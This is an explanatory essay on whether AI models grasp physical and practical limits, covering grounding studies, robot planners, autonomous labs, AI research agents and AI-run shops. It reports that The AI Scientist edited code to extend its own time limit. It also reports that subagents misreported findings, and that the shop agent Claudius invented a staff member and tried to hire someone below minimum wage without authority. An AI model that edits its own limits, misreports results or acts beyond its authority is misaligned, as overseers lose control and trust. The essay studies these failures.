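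Text-only models might score poorly because the information isn't in text, or because they have some of it and don't use it well. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on people's ratings of words, without adding any sensor. They calculated how similar words were to each other based on the model's sensory and motor ratings, and did the same with people's ratings. The correlation between the two sets of similarities rose from 0.192 before the training to 0.724 afterwards.

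Training on Dutch sensory ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.577, so the model hadn't simply memorised a list of English words. The training also made its ratings of bodily actions more like people's, although it had seen no ratings of actions. But training in a question-and-answer format helped very little. The sensory information still came from people who had turned their bodily experience into numbers. The result suggests that a model can acquire a good deal of sensory knowledge second-hand if people record it in a suitable form.

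Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, found that how a question is asked also matters for much newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave 21 models abstract words such as "justice" and asked for whatever properties or situations came to mind. People answer partly with feelings and bodily experiences, but the models relied more on associated words and listed fewer properties related to emotions and internal states. The correlation between the kinds of property that models and people listed was at most 0.37, while two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97.

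Larger models were no better at this. But when the researchers asked directly how strongly a word relates to colour, movement or emotion, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. Larger models did better on this task. The models apparently had much of the knowledge but didn't use it unless asked. The words in the free-listing task were abstract, so the results offer little direct evidence about doorways, but the pattern is the same as in the car wash puzzle, where the models failed to use a fact they almost certainly had.

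All these studies measure how closely a model's associations and ratings resemble people's, not whether it knows physical limits. A model could badly misjudge how much people use their torsos to experience flowers and still know that a long-stemmed rose won't stand up in an egg cup. A model that rates every word as a person would could still plan to carry a table through a wall.

### Tests of physical judgement

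IntPhys 2, a test that Meta released in 2025, measures physical judgement more directly. It borrows a method from research on babies, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. The test shows a model matched pairs of computer-generated videos, one physically possible and one impossible. In the impossible version, an object might vanish while behind a screen, change into something else, jump from one place to another or pass through a solid barrier. A model that can't tell the versions apart will be right about half the time.

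People scored almost perfectly, while most of the models, including systems trained on large amounts of video, scored close to chance. An earlier V-JEPA model had scored about 98% on the original IntPhys, which used simpler scenes, so doing well on simple scenes did not guarantee doing well on more complicated ones. These scores are from 2025 and may understate what current models can do.

It isn't clear why the models failed. Nearly all of the language models would have answered correctly if asked in words whether a ball can pass through a wall, so they may have known the rule but failed to track the ball through the video. For an agent with a camera, not knowing the rule and losing track of the ball would have similar results, because the agent can't apply a rule to an event it has misperceived.

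The test also covers only a small part of what an agent needs. Recognising that something impossible has just happened is different from predicting that a plan will fail. A person deciding whether to move the table would want to know how the agent handles weights, clearances and the order of steps, and a high or low score on disappearing balls could mislead them.

### How SayCan combined words with a robot's experience

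A robot needs to know both what is generally possible and what its own body can do from where it is. Psychologists use the term "affordances" for the actions that a situation allows a particular body to perform. In 2022, researchers at Google and its sister company Everyday Robots presented SayCan, a system that added information about affordances to a language model. It separates unusually clearly between general knowledge and knowledge of what the robot itself can do.

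SayCan starts with a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". When a person gives an instruction, the system scores every skill on the list:

score = (usefulness of the skill for the instruction) × (chance that it succeeds here).

The usefulness score is the probability a language model gives to the skill's description as the next step in carrying out the instruction. The model can't see the room, so the score depends only on the words.

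The chance of success comes from a value function, which is a learned estimate of the reward a robot can expect. During training, the robot gets a reward of 1 if it completes a skill and 0 if it fails. If *p* is its chance of success, the expected reward is

1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*,

so the estimate can serve as the chance of success. Its input includes the robot's current camera image, so it changes as the robot and the objects move.

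Suppose someone has spilled a drink. The language model gives picking up a sponge a score of 0.5 and picking up a towel a score of 0.3, because people more often mention sponges. But the sponge is out of reach, so the value function gives the robot only a 0.1 chance of picking it up, compared with 0.8 for the towel. The scores are

- sponge: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
- towel: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

and the robot goes for the towel. If someone then puts the sponge next to the robot and its chance of success rises to 0.9, its score becomes 0.45 and it wins. The language model's opinion of sponges has not changed at all. After each skill, the system adds that step to the text and scores the whole list again, until the highest-scoring option is to stop.

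The researchers tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them and carried it out successfully for 74%. Without the value function, the share of correct sequences fell to 67%. So the robot's experience improved the plans, though the language model could choose a reasonable sequence for most instructions without it.

The multiplication compares skills with each other but doesn't test whether any of them is good enough. If the towel is also out of reach, with a 0.1 chance of success, its score falls to 0.03. The sponge now scores higher, at 0.05, and the robot attempts an action that will fail nine times out of ten. A designer could prevent this by requiring a minimum chance of success and having the robot ask for help below it. That would reduce the false continue rate but cause some false stops.

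The score also covers only the next skill. If finding the towel, picking it up and wiping the table each independently have a 0.8 chance of success, the whole job succeeds only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The system can estimate chances only for skills the robot has practised, so it has no estimate for moving a table if nobody put that skill on the list.

### Newer robots

Later systems put more of this work into a single model. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, so it doesn't have to choose from a fixed list of named skills. Google DeepMind released one such model, Gemini Robotics, in March 2025. Physical Intelligence, Figure and Nvidia developed competing models around the same time.

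Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, also divides the work between two models. One looks at the scene, makes a plan and judges whether each step has worked, and the other turns the steps into movements. Unlike SayCan's language model, the planner can see the room, so it can notice that the sponge is out of reach or that the robot's last grasp failed. Without SayCan's two separate numbers, however, a person can no longer see how much of a decision came from general knowledge and how much from the robot's chance of success. If the planner states a chance of success in words, it may be as overconfident as the coding agents were.

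In 2025, Andon Labs, the company behind the Stockholm café, tried to measure whether a planner that can see is also practical, using a test called Butter-Bench. The test put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a laser range sensor, and asked them to help deliver butter in an office. The robot was deliberately simple, and ordinary software handled the fine control, so most of the difficulty was in deciding what to do.

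The robot had to find the delivered packages and work out which was likely to contain butter, for example from a label about refrigeration. It had to notice when the person who wanted the butter was no longer in the expected place, and stay until it had confirmation that someone had taken the butter. It also had to break a long route into shorter stages.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks on average, compared with 95% for people controlling the same robot. The models did worst at planning routes with several stages and at the social parts of the job. A version of Gemini that Google trained specifically to reason about the physical world did worse than the general one. When people failed, it was mostly because they didn't wait for confirmation.

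This was a small test with one robot, and the models are now about a year old, so the 40% is a poor guide to current performance. The comparison with people is more informative because they used the same robot with the same limited view. Better sensors alone would not have closed the gap between the models and people, because some failures, such as leaving before the person had taken the butter, had little to do with perception and more to do with understanding the purpose of a delivery.

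### Finding out what is in the room

The evidence that a model needs senses is much stronger for the current state of a room than for general rules. A model can't learn from training, on text or on video, whether there is a bicycle in the hall today. It has to get that information from outside, though not necessarily through its own eyes. A person can type "there's a bicycle in the hall", a stock program can report that there are no eggs, and a thermometer can send the text "4 °C". Chalmers is tentatively inclined to count a language model's processing of such translated input as a sort of sensing. In practice, the label matters little as long as the report is accurate, contains the relevant detail and arrives in time.

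Each of these conditions can fail. A person describing the hall may leave out the low ceiling lamp because it didn't seem important, and the agent would have no reason to ask about it. A camera would record the lamp anyway, but the agent would still have to notice it in the image and connect it with the height of the table.

Reports also go out of date. Suppose that each hour there is a 5% chance that something changes in the hall of a busy house that would affect the plan. The chance that a report is still good after *t* hours is 0.95ᵗ, which is only about 66% after eight hours. An agent that looks carefully in the morning and sends the movers in the afternoon takes the same considerable risk whether it used a camera or a written note.

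Looking again takes much less effort in a hallway than in a warehouse across town, so the agent has to decide when checking is worthwhile. If a failed delivery costs $200 and a phone call to check costs $5, the agent should call whenever there is more than a 2.5% chance that the call would reveal an obstacle in time. In this house, that chance passes 2.5% about half an hour after a report. Agents seem to check too little even when checking takes almost no effort, as in the step-by-step planning experiment.

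## Can a system find the limits by running its own experiments?

An agent can find out whether there is a bicycle in the hall by asking someone or looking through a camera. Other limits are harder to find because nobody knows them yet. For example, nobody can know whether a new glue will hold on a particular plastic until someone tries it. An agent that can run the trial itself might find limits that it couldn't have learned from its training or its supervisor.

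### The experimental loop

Experimenters work in a loop. They form a hypothesis, for example that warming the plastic will make the glue hold. They design an experiment to test it, run the experiment and measure the result. Then they revise the hypothesis and start again. In a closed loop, a machine does all this without waiting for a person to interpret each result. People still do part of the work in the best-known "autonomous laboratories", but which part varies widely.

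OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and physics, where researchers can often evaluate an idea without physical experiments. Protein design illustrates this difference. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that attach to a target molecule. Each model's designs worked more than 20% of the time across 15 targets, but the rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*, two outside firms made and tested the designs, a step that still takes weeks.

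If every target had a 20% success rate, ten designs would give an 89% chance of at least one that works (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Anyone relying on that average would badly overestimate the odds for the hardest targets. The models had been trained on a great deal of information about proteins, but it took a laboratory test to show which targets were hard.

### When to give up

An experiment that fails does not prove that a method is impossible. Suppose an agent thinks a method is 70% likely to be feasible, and that a feasible method works in 30% of trials. An infeasible one never works. After *n* failures in a row, the probability that the method is feasible is

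(0.7 × 0.7ⁿ) / (0.7 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.3).

Suppose an agent starts with a 70% belief that a method is feasible. If a feasible method fails 70% of the time, independently on each attempt, and an infeasible one always fails, the probability that the method is feasible falls to 44% after three straight failures and 28% after five.

Whether to try again also depends on the cost of a trial. If success is worth $1,000 and a feasible method works in 30% of trials, the next trial is worth at most $300 multiplied by the probability that the method is feasible.

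| Failures so far | Chance the method is feasible | Chance the next trial works | Most the next trial is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 21% | $210 |
| 1 | 62% | 19% | $186 |
| 3 | 44% | 13% | $133 |
| 5 | 28% | 8% | $85 |
| 10 | 6% | 2% | $19 |

If each trial costs $100, the agent should stop after five failures. If each costs $20, it should stop after ten. At $250 it shouldn't start, although the method is probably feasible. The agent only has to consider whether the next trial is worth its cost, because each failure makes further trials less promising.

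Stopping at the right time still leads to some mistakes. An agent that always stops after five failures in a row will abandon about 17% of feasible methods. Avoiding these false stops would take more effort than it's worth.

The calculation assumes the trials are independent. If all five failed because of the same mislabelled bottle, they provide little more evidence than one failure. The calculation also assumes the agent can recognise a success, which is sometimes the hardest part.

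### Adam and A-Lab

*The Automation of Science*, a 2009 paper by Ross King and colleagues, describes Adam, a robot scientist at Aberystwyth University. Biologists had inferred from the reactions in yeast that it must have certain enzymes, but they didn't know which genes produce them. Adam used a logical model of yeast's chemistry to propose candidate genes. It then grew yeast strains that lacked those genes, added various nutrients and measured how well the yeast grew. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses.

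People had built the model and supplied the yeast strains. They also restocked the machine, removed its waste and repeated some of the experiments by hand. Adam could test only one kind of hypothesis, but this made it easier to automate the full cycle of experiment and interpretation, because the designers had decided in advance what a change in growth would mean.

It is harder to decide in advance how to interpret measurements of a new material. In 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues presented A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders. People gave it a list of compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Programs trained on published recipes chose the ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Other programs then used each product's X-ray pattern to infer which compounds it contained. If less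 than half of the product was the target compound, A-Lab tried another recipe.

The paper claimed that A-Lab made 41 of 58 new compounds in 17 days. For six of the 41, the first recipes had produced none of the target compound, and the laboratory used those failures to find a better recipe.

Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined the X-ray data by hand and concluded that A-Lab hadn't discovered any new materials. They found that the automated analysis often fitted the data badly. The predictions also assumed that each element in a compound has its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas in real materials two elements often share the same positions at random. Leeman and colleagues thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

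Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley group, replied that a person could have analysed the data better, but that the group had aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. He maintained that the laboratory had made the compounds. The robots clearly mixed and heated the powders and varied the recipes without constant help, but this doesn't answer the objection that the system misidentified the results.

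When most trials fail, a small error rate in the analysis can make many of the reported successes false. Suppose that 20 of 100 trials produce the target. If the analysis correctly identifies 19 of them but also wrongly accepts a quarter of the 80 failures, the laboratory will report 39 successes, and 20 of them will be false. It will also stop trying to make those 20 compounds, because its programs have recorded them as already made.

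### GPT-5 and the cost of a protein

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Biologists break cells open and mix the resulting liquid, called lysate, with DNA that encodes the desired protein. They also add salts, sugars and other chemicals, and nobody can calculate the best combination from theory. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 and an automated laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks searched for a cheaper combination. The test protein glows, so an instrument could measure how much each mixture produced, which left much less room for dispute than there was over A-Lab's powders.

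GPT-5 designed the experiments for plates with 384 small wells, which typically held four copies each of 78 mixtures. A validation program rejected designs that the laboratory couldn't carry out. Robots then combined the ingredients, usually left them for about 20 hours and measured the glow. Software returned the results to GPT-5, which interpreted them in written notes and designed the next round. In six months, the laboratory completed six rounds and tested 29,527 mixtures.

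The cheapest mixture produced the protein at $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 in the best earlier published result, by Olsen and colleagues. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it produces, so the comparison is roughly

$1,676 / 2.4 ≈ $698 and $1,283 / 3.04 ≈ $422.

About half of the improvement came from a cheaper mixture and half from a higher yield.

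It is difficult to tell how much of this was due to GPT-5. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe, and the laboratory's standard protocol fixed both at lower amounts. Most of the saving per litre therefore probably came from the protocol, which people wrote. GPT-5's task was to find a mixture of the other ingredients that would still give a high yield.

Between the third and fourth rounds, people also improved the lysate, changed the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper by Olsen and colleagues. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but the effects of these changes can't be separated. Smith and colleagues compared their results with the published figures for the earlier recipe, without testing that recipe on their own equipment. They also don't report how well a standard optimisation program would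 have done with the same number of trials.

But costs kept falling in the last two rounds, after those changes, which suggests that the loop was finding something useful. Before GPT-5 had access to the earlier paper, it had used its general knowledge to suggest several chemicals that turned out to be important in that paper's recipe. The experiments then showed how much to use. For example, mixtures with 5–10 millimoles of potassium phosphate per litre gave strong yields, while those with more than 25 gave almost none.

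Besides writing the robots' protocols, people prepared and loaded the chemicals, bought new ones at GPT-5's request, and tested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes. GPT-5 identified in its early notes that yields from copies of the same mixture varied by over 40%, but it could not solve the problem. Ginkgo's staff reduced the typical variation to 17% by diluting some of the chemicals and replacing or adjusting others.

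After running the 480 plates, the team found serious design errors in only two. In one, GPT-5 had converted units incorrectly, so each well contained only glucose and ribose and produced no protein. This low error rate depended on the validation program, though. Some designs failed validation, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as needed.

The limits the loop found may also depend heavily on the protein and the container. The cheapest recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture in the plates. When the team used another of the best recipes to make twelve other proteins, they detected nine, and only six had yields high enough to show up in a standard laboratory test. Someone who wanted to make a different protein, or use a different container, might have to repeat much of the search.

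### A disputed discovery

A system can also look for unknown facts in data that people have already collected. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a finding from the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes, contains distinctive repeated DNA sequences.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's scientists wrote the initial instructions, and about 950 Claude agents then spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and chose 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats next to the gene for one such enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic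 called the combination ART. The agents chose which leads to follow, but people carried out all the laboratory experiments.

According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, data from a 2022 experiment already showed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules during an infection. Anthropic's scientists put the repeats into *E. coli* and found that they produced RNA there too. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses this RNA, so nobody knows what ART does. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, University of Minnesota geneticist Aaron Engelhart called the results interesting but preliminary.

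Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the system was new. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his group had studied it for four years and had identified the RNA repeats more than a year earlier, partly by analysing the same 2022 data. The group hadn't published the work, but Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes. He worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

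Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team couldn't read them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Journalists reviewed messages and other records that seemed to confirm Claude's extensive involvement in Mestre's research. Those records support his claim to have found the system first, but they don't show that his work reached the agents. Mestre acknowledged that the overlap could be a coincidence, since many people in the field do similar work. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that Anthropic had acknowledged earlier research identifying the enzyme and claimed only to have recognised the pattern of repeats beside it.

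If the agents found the pattern independently, they are good at noticing unusual features in a huge amount of data, even if another group noticed them first. If they had some trace of Mestre's work, the search is much weaker evidence that they could find something nobody knew. An outsider can't tell which happened without examining what led the agents to the repeats. In either case, the agents didn't run a closed experimental loop, because they couldn't test what ART does.

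### Research that runs on a computer

A system can test its own ideas much more easily in AI research, because it can run most of the experiments as programs. In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented The AI Scientist, a system that proposed ideas, modified code that people had written as a starting point, ran experiments and wrote papers for about $15 each. In some runs, when an experiment exceeded the time limit that people had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

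Joeran Beel and colleagues (2025) tested the system independently. Coding errors stopped five of its twelve experiments, and it sometimes described well-known ideas as new. A second version no longer needed the starting code. Sakana's staff chose three of its papers and submitted them to a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Reviewers who didn't know which papers came from an AI scored one of the three above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as it had agreed to. Sakana judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

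Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that blind review is a poor test of such systems. A developer can easily generate many papers, submit them all and report only the successes. Reviewers also disagree a lot. When NeurIPS, another large conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

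Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not made public, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed from the data it was designed for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for its own use and a separate budget for computing.

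The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis's group had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People had to fix a bug in the software around the model, gave the agents an extra day and asked them to make their papers more readable.

The original authors rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They considered the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but thought the experiments were poorly chosen and didn't support the conclusions. The agents had tested the hypotheses on small datasets, many of them artificial or chosen by hand, and dropped the hypotheses when the results were negative.

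The failed-trials calculation helps explain why this was a mistake. Suppose a small experiment would detect a real effect only 30% of the time. If the agent starts out 70% confident that the effect exists, one negative result should lower its confidence only to 62%. In the project on changes in data, the agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and then argued that the kind of detector it wanted was impossible. It had about 110 hours left but never returned to look for another solution.

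The agents also had plenty of warning that their papers weren't good enough, because a separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but mixed them with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding qualifications. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the projects, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for larger tests or for writing the paper. It improved on the first attempt by finding and using real data that had changed over time.

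Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approaches. The instructions required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed to answer the question, which may have encouraged the negative conclusions. Some of the leading authors had argued that AI is unlikely to improve itself at a runaway pace soon, and they acknowledge that this could have affected their choices. But the low scores came from specific faults that other readers can check, and a second model run in different software had most of the same problems.

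The agents didn't invent positive results. Copies of the model working on smaller parts of a project misreported their findings five times, and the main agent caught the error each time. The main problem was how the agents decided what to try next.

### Whether models explore enough

Researchers have studied this problem in much simpler tasks, such as the multi-armed bandit problem. A player repeatedly chooses from several buttons, each with its own fixed but unknown probability of paying out. The player has to balance pressing less familiar buttons to learn about them (exploration) against pressing the one that has paid best so far (exploitation).

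Suppose one of five buttons pays out 60% of the time and the others 40%. A player presses each button once, then always presses the one with the highest average so far. The best button has a 40% chance of paying nothing on its first press, and there is an 87% chance that at least one of the others pays (1 − 0.6⁴). Both happen in about 35% of games, and the player then never presses the best button again, because its average stays at zero while another button's average is always higher.

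Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues found in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024) that models often behaved much like this player. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on problems of this type with many prompts. In the main experiments, only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only with a prompt that encouraged exploration, asked for step-by-step reasoning and included a summary of each button's results. Other software had calculated that summary, and in a real experiment people may not know in advance what it should contain.

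Those models are old, and reasoning models may explore better. In a 2025 study, Lan Pan and colleagues had people and models play a game where players combine elements to discover new ones. Most of the models discovered fewer than people did, but OpenAI's o1 discovered more. Kirgis's group also got better papers from Opus 4.8 with reasoning than without it, although the agents still settled too early. Newer models can also have trouble learning from repeated trials. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment at the research institute Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept notes while playing a complex board game but hadn't improved after 30 attempts.

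Telling an agent to explore for longer may not be enough. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents settle too quickly in trial runs, so they added a rule that agents should explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a reviewing copy of the model approved an earlier start. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods. It got some positive results from the first method, ignored the other two and ended its exploration after five hours.

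The protein experiments avoided some of this because of how people organised them. Each plate had room for 78 mixtures, so GPT-5 had to try many alternatives at once and couldn't end the search after a few disappointing results. In the last round, people also selected its designs partly for variety. People may therefore get better results by giving an agent a fixed number of trials to spread over several methods than by letting it decide when it has tried enough.

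### Limits that are expensive to test

Even an agent that explores well will have trouble learning about rare failures. If one trial in 1,000 fails, the agent will probably see no failures in its first 100 trials. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, it needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure, or 3,000 trials for a rate of one in 1,000. An automated laboratory can run that many reactions in a few weeks, but an agent that places ten orders a week for a café would need almost six years.

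Some results also take too long to arrive. The protein reactions usually finished within a day, so GPT-5 could learn from one round before designing the next. Running 1,000 tests at once can make an estimate of whether a floor coating will last ten years more precise, but it doesn't produce the answer any sooner. Engineers speed up such tests with heat or heavy wear, but they must already know how these conditions compare with ten years of normal use.

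A dangerous trial costs more than its materials. Suppose a $20 experiment has a 1% chance of starting a fire that would do $50,000 of damage. Its expected cost is

20 + (0.01 × 50,000) = $520.

If success is worth $1,000 and the method has the same chances as before, even the first trial is worth only $210. An agent that counts only the $20 would keep going until the tenth failure, with a roughly 10% chance of starting a fire by then. The agent also can't safely learn the 1% figure from its own trials, so it has to learn it from other people's accidents.

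Some decisions allow only one trial. A café manager who signs a ten-year lease can't use the result to choose a better lease for the same ten years. Renting a stall for a month first would provide some information, but a plan that works on a small scale can fail on a larger one, just as the protein recipe did well in tubes but badly in plates.

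## What happened when models ran real shops

A shopkeeper has to know what a product costs, what people will pay for it, what the law allows and who has the keys. Nobody can list all of this in advance, so running a shop is a good test of whether a model can manage without a supervisor. Andon Labs has put models in charge of several small businesses since early 2025. The models have become much better at setting prices, but most of the businesses have lost money, and people have often had to step in.

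### A fridge in an office

The first shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run it under the nickname Claudius, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could search the web, and it kept notes on things like its cash balance because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

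Anthropic reported that Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused when staff tried to order harmful things. It was much worse at making money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. The six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. When staff started ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, it quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, so it sold them at a loss. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

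It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. If an item costs the shop *C* and has a list price of *P*, the discounted price covers the cost only if

0.75*P* ≥ *C*, or *P* ≥ 1.33*C*.

Any item marked up by less than a third would therefore lose money on nearly every sale. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

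Claudius was also wrong about its own abilities. At the end of March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this. Sonnet 3.7, the model behind Claudius, would almost certainly have answered correctly if someone had asked whether a language model can deliver products in person.

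Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. But it expected better tools, stricter instructions and newer models to fix most of the failures, and it then tried all three.

### Checklists and a chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It now had a system for tracking customers, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and a browser for comparing suppliers. It could also create payment links, so customers paid before it ordered. It still needed a person to make purchases. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and the weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

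Anthropic says that requiring Claudius to follow set procedures was one of the most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its new instructions required it to research both before replying. Its prices were then higher and its delivery times longer, but both were more realistic. This fits the planner–executor results, where models caught far more impossible tasks when they had to compare the job with their tools before starting.

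The test wasn't controlled, though, because the new models, tools and instructions all arrived over the same few months, while customers were also getting tired of haggling. Anthropic's view that the procedures helped is plausible, but nobody measured how much they helped.

Adding a manager worked less well. Anthropic made a second agent, Seymour Cash, chief executive to set Claudius's sales targets and approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many.

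The extra refunds could easily cancel out the savings from fewer discounts. Suppose every item sells for $10, and the shop used to give 100 discounts of 25% and 10 full refunds a month. Those would cost it $250 + $100 = $350. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, the cost would be $50 + $300, which is also $350.

Anthropic suspects that the business started making money despite its chief executive, Seymour. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. The two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a separate job. A manager with the same model and information as the agent it supervises will probably repeat that agent's mistakes, whereas a checklist makes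 the agent look up facts it would otherwise guess.

### Onions and a security guard

An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. Seymour proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and one side would pay the other the difference between $0.65 and the actual price. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts, and Seymour cancelled the plan.

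Even if the contract had been legal, it would have been a strange one for a snack shop. If the January price had been $0.80, the shop would have owed 400 × $0.15 = $60, and it was charging nothing to take that risk.

Few human shopkeepers have heard of the Onion Futures Act either, so the agents can largely be excused for missing it. Claudius made a less excusable mistake when an employee reported shoplifting. It tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. Minimum wage laws are common knowledge, and anyone offering an hourly wage should think to check them. In both cases the agents hadn't looked for the problem themselves, but they dropped the plan once someone explained it.

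### A boutique with two clerks

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco that sells things like candles, books and games. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found contractors for the renovation, chose the stock and hired two clerks by phone. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) puts their pay at $22–24 an hour. There were no price tags, so customers had to ask Luna for prices by telephone.

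KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Its break-even estimate was more sensible. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports that Luna thought the shop had to earn about $500 a day. Rent and two full-time clerks would cost roughly $15,500 a month, or $515 a day, so the figure is about right if it means what is left after paying for the goods. If half the price of each item goes to the supplier, the shop would need sales of about $1,030 a day, or 37 of its $28 mugs.

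It doesn't seem to have come close. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that the shop lost $13,000 in its first weeks and closed for three days because Luna had scheduled nobody to work. In September, an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon. The balance was down to $60,000.

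That would be a loss of $40,000 in about five months, but rent and wages alone should have cost more than $70,000 by then. Either sales covered some of the difference or Andon Labs paid some of the bills from another account. The shop has almost certainly lost money, but the balance is not a reliable measure of how much.

### The rule Luna forgot

One of the clerks was late to 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna warned the clerk and arranged extra training, but took no further action. Eventually Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the clerk was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision.

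Lukas Petersson, who founded Andon Labs with Axel Backlund, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. He has also described these businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026), but people made the most important decision here, to raise the matter at all. Asking whether someone is still a good fit also hints at the answer. The dismissal shows that Luna could apply a rule it had been told to find, but not that it would have reached the same conclusion alone.

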